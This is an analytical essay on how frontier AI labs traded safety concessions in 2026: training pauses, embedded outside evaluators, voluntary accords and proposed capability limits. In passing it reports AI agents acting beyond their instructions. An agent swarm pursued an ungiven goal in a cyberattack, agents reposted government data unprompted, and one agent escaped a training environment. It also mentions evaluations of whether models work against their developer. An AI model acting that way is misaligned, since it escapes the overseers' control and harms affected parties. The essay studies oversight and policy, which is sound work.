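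OpenAI also needed to retain staff. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Altman presented the pause as a first move. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

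Osgood's GRIT requires a party to announce a conciliatory step in advance. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the two-week pause only after it ended, so other labs had no time to match it.

### Amodei's offer and Altman's reply

The clearest exchange between labs came on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that day, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued a goal nobody had given them, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

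Amodei did not propose to halt training. He wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
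- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei cites banking as the precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied publicly.

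Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators fits GRIT better than the August pause does. The company announced a specific step, attached no conditions and invited others to copy it, and a rival responded within hours. Admitting evaluators would also make later steps easier to check. But a lab that promises to admit them gives up little until they arrive and start asking for documents.

### A second pause and a White House accord

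OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on about 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. In one case, agents had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to an agent that had escaped from a training environment. It set no date for resuming, saying only that it first needed to be confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again in future.

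No other lab is known to have paused in return, and the government did not encourage any to. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. He had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. The companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a looser commitment than the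 one Amodei and Altman had made two weeks earlier.

### What the evaluators received

Anthropic began with a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, it said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is not an entirely disinterested judge of whether AI is safe.

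METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees received workspace, company equipment and access to Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

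OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model planned to do so. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

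The terms allow less access than an employee has. OpenAI provides what it thinks each assessment needs. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

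*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspected a retreat to the weaker promise because OpenAI had described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge. OpenAI thus reciprocated Anthropic's concession in full on the first day but only in part two months later. Osgood would have accepted that response, since he let the rival choose what form its response took, but the gap between the pledge and the programme matters if other labs treat OpenAI's version as the standard.

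Access during training lets evaluators find problems earlier than they could under the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

### The Paris Call and the moves of 30 November

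On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so few actions would clearly break the promise and violations would be hard to detect. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

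Anthropic's largest sacrifice was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei disclosed the delay in his second essay, on 30 November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he was prepared to extend the delay if the safety work was not finished.

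Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. This addresses the feedback loop that worried Amodei in September, though he described the measure as only a small step towards a speed limit. If a lab trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of each cycle, and other research could continue meanwhile.

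Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

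To measure capability they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is exact and takes little compute to measure, but a shared limit would require labs to use the same test text. Perplexity could also fail to reflect progress, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

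Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. The timing suggests that their essay was a reply to Amodei's, but at least part of it was probably in preparation before his appeared, because OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity a week earlier and published the company's own scores. Publishing the scores was a small concession, because rivals can learn from them.

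| Move | When announced | Cost to the lab | Could outsiders check it? | Did a rival return it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | On signing | Very low | Nothing to check | Staff of several labs signed together |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, August | Apparently afterwards | Delayed research, plus monitoring | No | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators, September | In advance | Staff time, money and some secrecy | Yes, within limits | Yes, by OpenAI in a narrower form |
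| OpenAI's second pause, September | As it began | Significant, by OpenAI's account | No | No |
| White House accord, September | On signing | Low so far | Partly, through audits | Six companies signed together |
| Paris Call, November | On signing | Low | Hardly | Ten companies signed together |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, November | After it had begun | Significant in a close race | Possibly by METR | Not by early December |
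| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | In advance | Small | Possibly by METR | Not by early December |

### Promises kept and models released

By early December, Anthropic had outside evaluators working, and OpenAI had signed up four organisations on narrower terms. OpenAI had carried out its August pause. Anthropic's delay still had a month to run, and the waiting period would not take effect until its next frontier model. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but governments had not built the tools for pacing that the July signatories wanted.

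Labs kept releasing new models throughout this period. Meta, which had joined the White House accord, introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day it signed the Paris Call, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the group's index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169.

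The best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-week delay loses 1.6 points, while the five-point jump from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 equals more than four months of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A lab that worked twice as fast but lost six weeks of the year would still make about 77% more progress than in the year before. The delays made the labs slower than they could have been, but the labs were still accelerating.

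OpenAI's two pauses also weaken the claim that no lab can slow down by itself. In mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic still had the two strongest public models. This shows only that a leading lab can pause for a few weeks and stay near the front. It is poor evidence about a year-long pause or a lab in fifth place.

### How much outsiders can verify

METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report is the best evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can find. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect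 a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and no rival lab could have corrected them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these employees. The review partly answers this argument, because METR criticised Anthropic bluntly and publicly despite these ties.

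The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. A bad grade from INPO raised a nuclear plant's insurance costs and could bring in a regulator, but an unfavourable report from METR has no automatic consequence. METR can report publicly that a lab has broken its word, but it depends on customers, staff, investors or governments to act on the report.

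### The sceptics' case

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to hold back competitors. Critics made the same charge against the July statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) described some merit in both this charge and the complaint that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

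Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that California's law, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. His November proposals would also be odd for a company seeking protection from competitors. He wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. But mandatory testing and embedded evaluators would burden a new competitor more than a company that can spend a billion dollars on them. A size threshold like California's would remove much of that disadvantage.

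The government objects to a pause mainly because of competition from China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei partly agrees. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he estimates the American lead at six to twelve months at most. He wants to use some of that lead for safety while export controls on chips preserve the rest.

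Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes the same short lead but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. This resembles Osgood's method, but the first step is far larger than Osgood advised.

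Many people doubt that the labs are sincere about restraint. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished there were someone who could do something about it. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice. The reaction is also encouraging, because a lab that doesn't expect investors to punish it has less reason to avoid the next delay.

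### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law gives some legal weight to what a lab says publicly about its safeguards. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the proceeds of Anthropic's share sale.

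New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

These laws let the companies decide much of what their compliance documents say. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote these documents separately from their more ambitious policies, which remain voluntary. None of the three sets of rules requires a 14-day wait or evaluators with an employee's access. A lab that abandoned either commitment would break only a norm, unless it had added that commitment to its binding document. Amodei wants legislation to close this gap by requiring embedded evaluators, limiting how fast AI may improve itself, and blocking models that cross certain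 thresholds without matching safeguards.

A law would also solve the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. So far the labs have avoided the problem by acting separately or signing government-sponsored texts. Altman and Brockman's proposal would raise it more directly, because an agreement among competitors to cap what their products can do looks much like an agreement to limit output.

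Alaga and Schuett (2023) had addressed these difficulties in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which then pause related work. The labs analyse the danger and resume only once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to hold labs to the scheme: public pressure, a contract between the labs, a shared auditor or a law. They single out antitrust as an obstacle labs would have to overcome first.

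OpenAI's actions in August matched the first half of this scheme. It tested Astra, could not rule out a critical capability, told the public and slowed down. Under a coordinated pausing agreement, its announcement on 7 August would have obliged Anthropic to halt related work. Anthropic instead relied on its own safeguards and did not pause, and a week after the announcement it published a report explaining why it did not need to. By November METR was working inside both companies, as a shared auditor would, but it had no power to make either of them stop.
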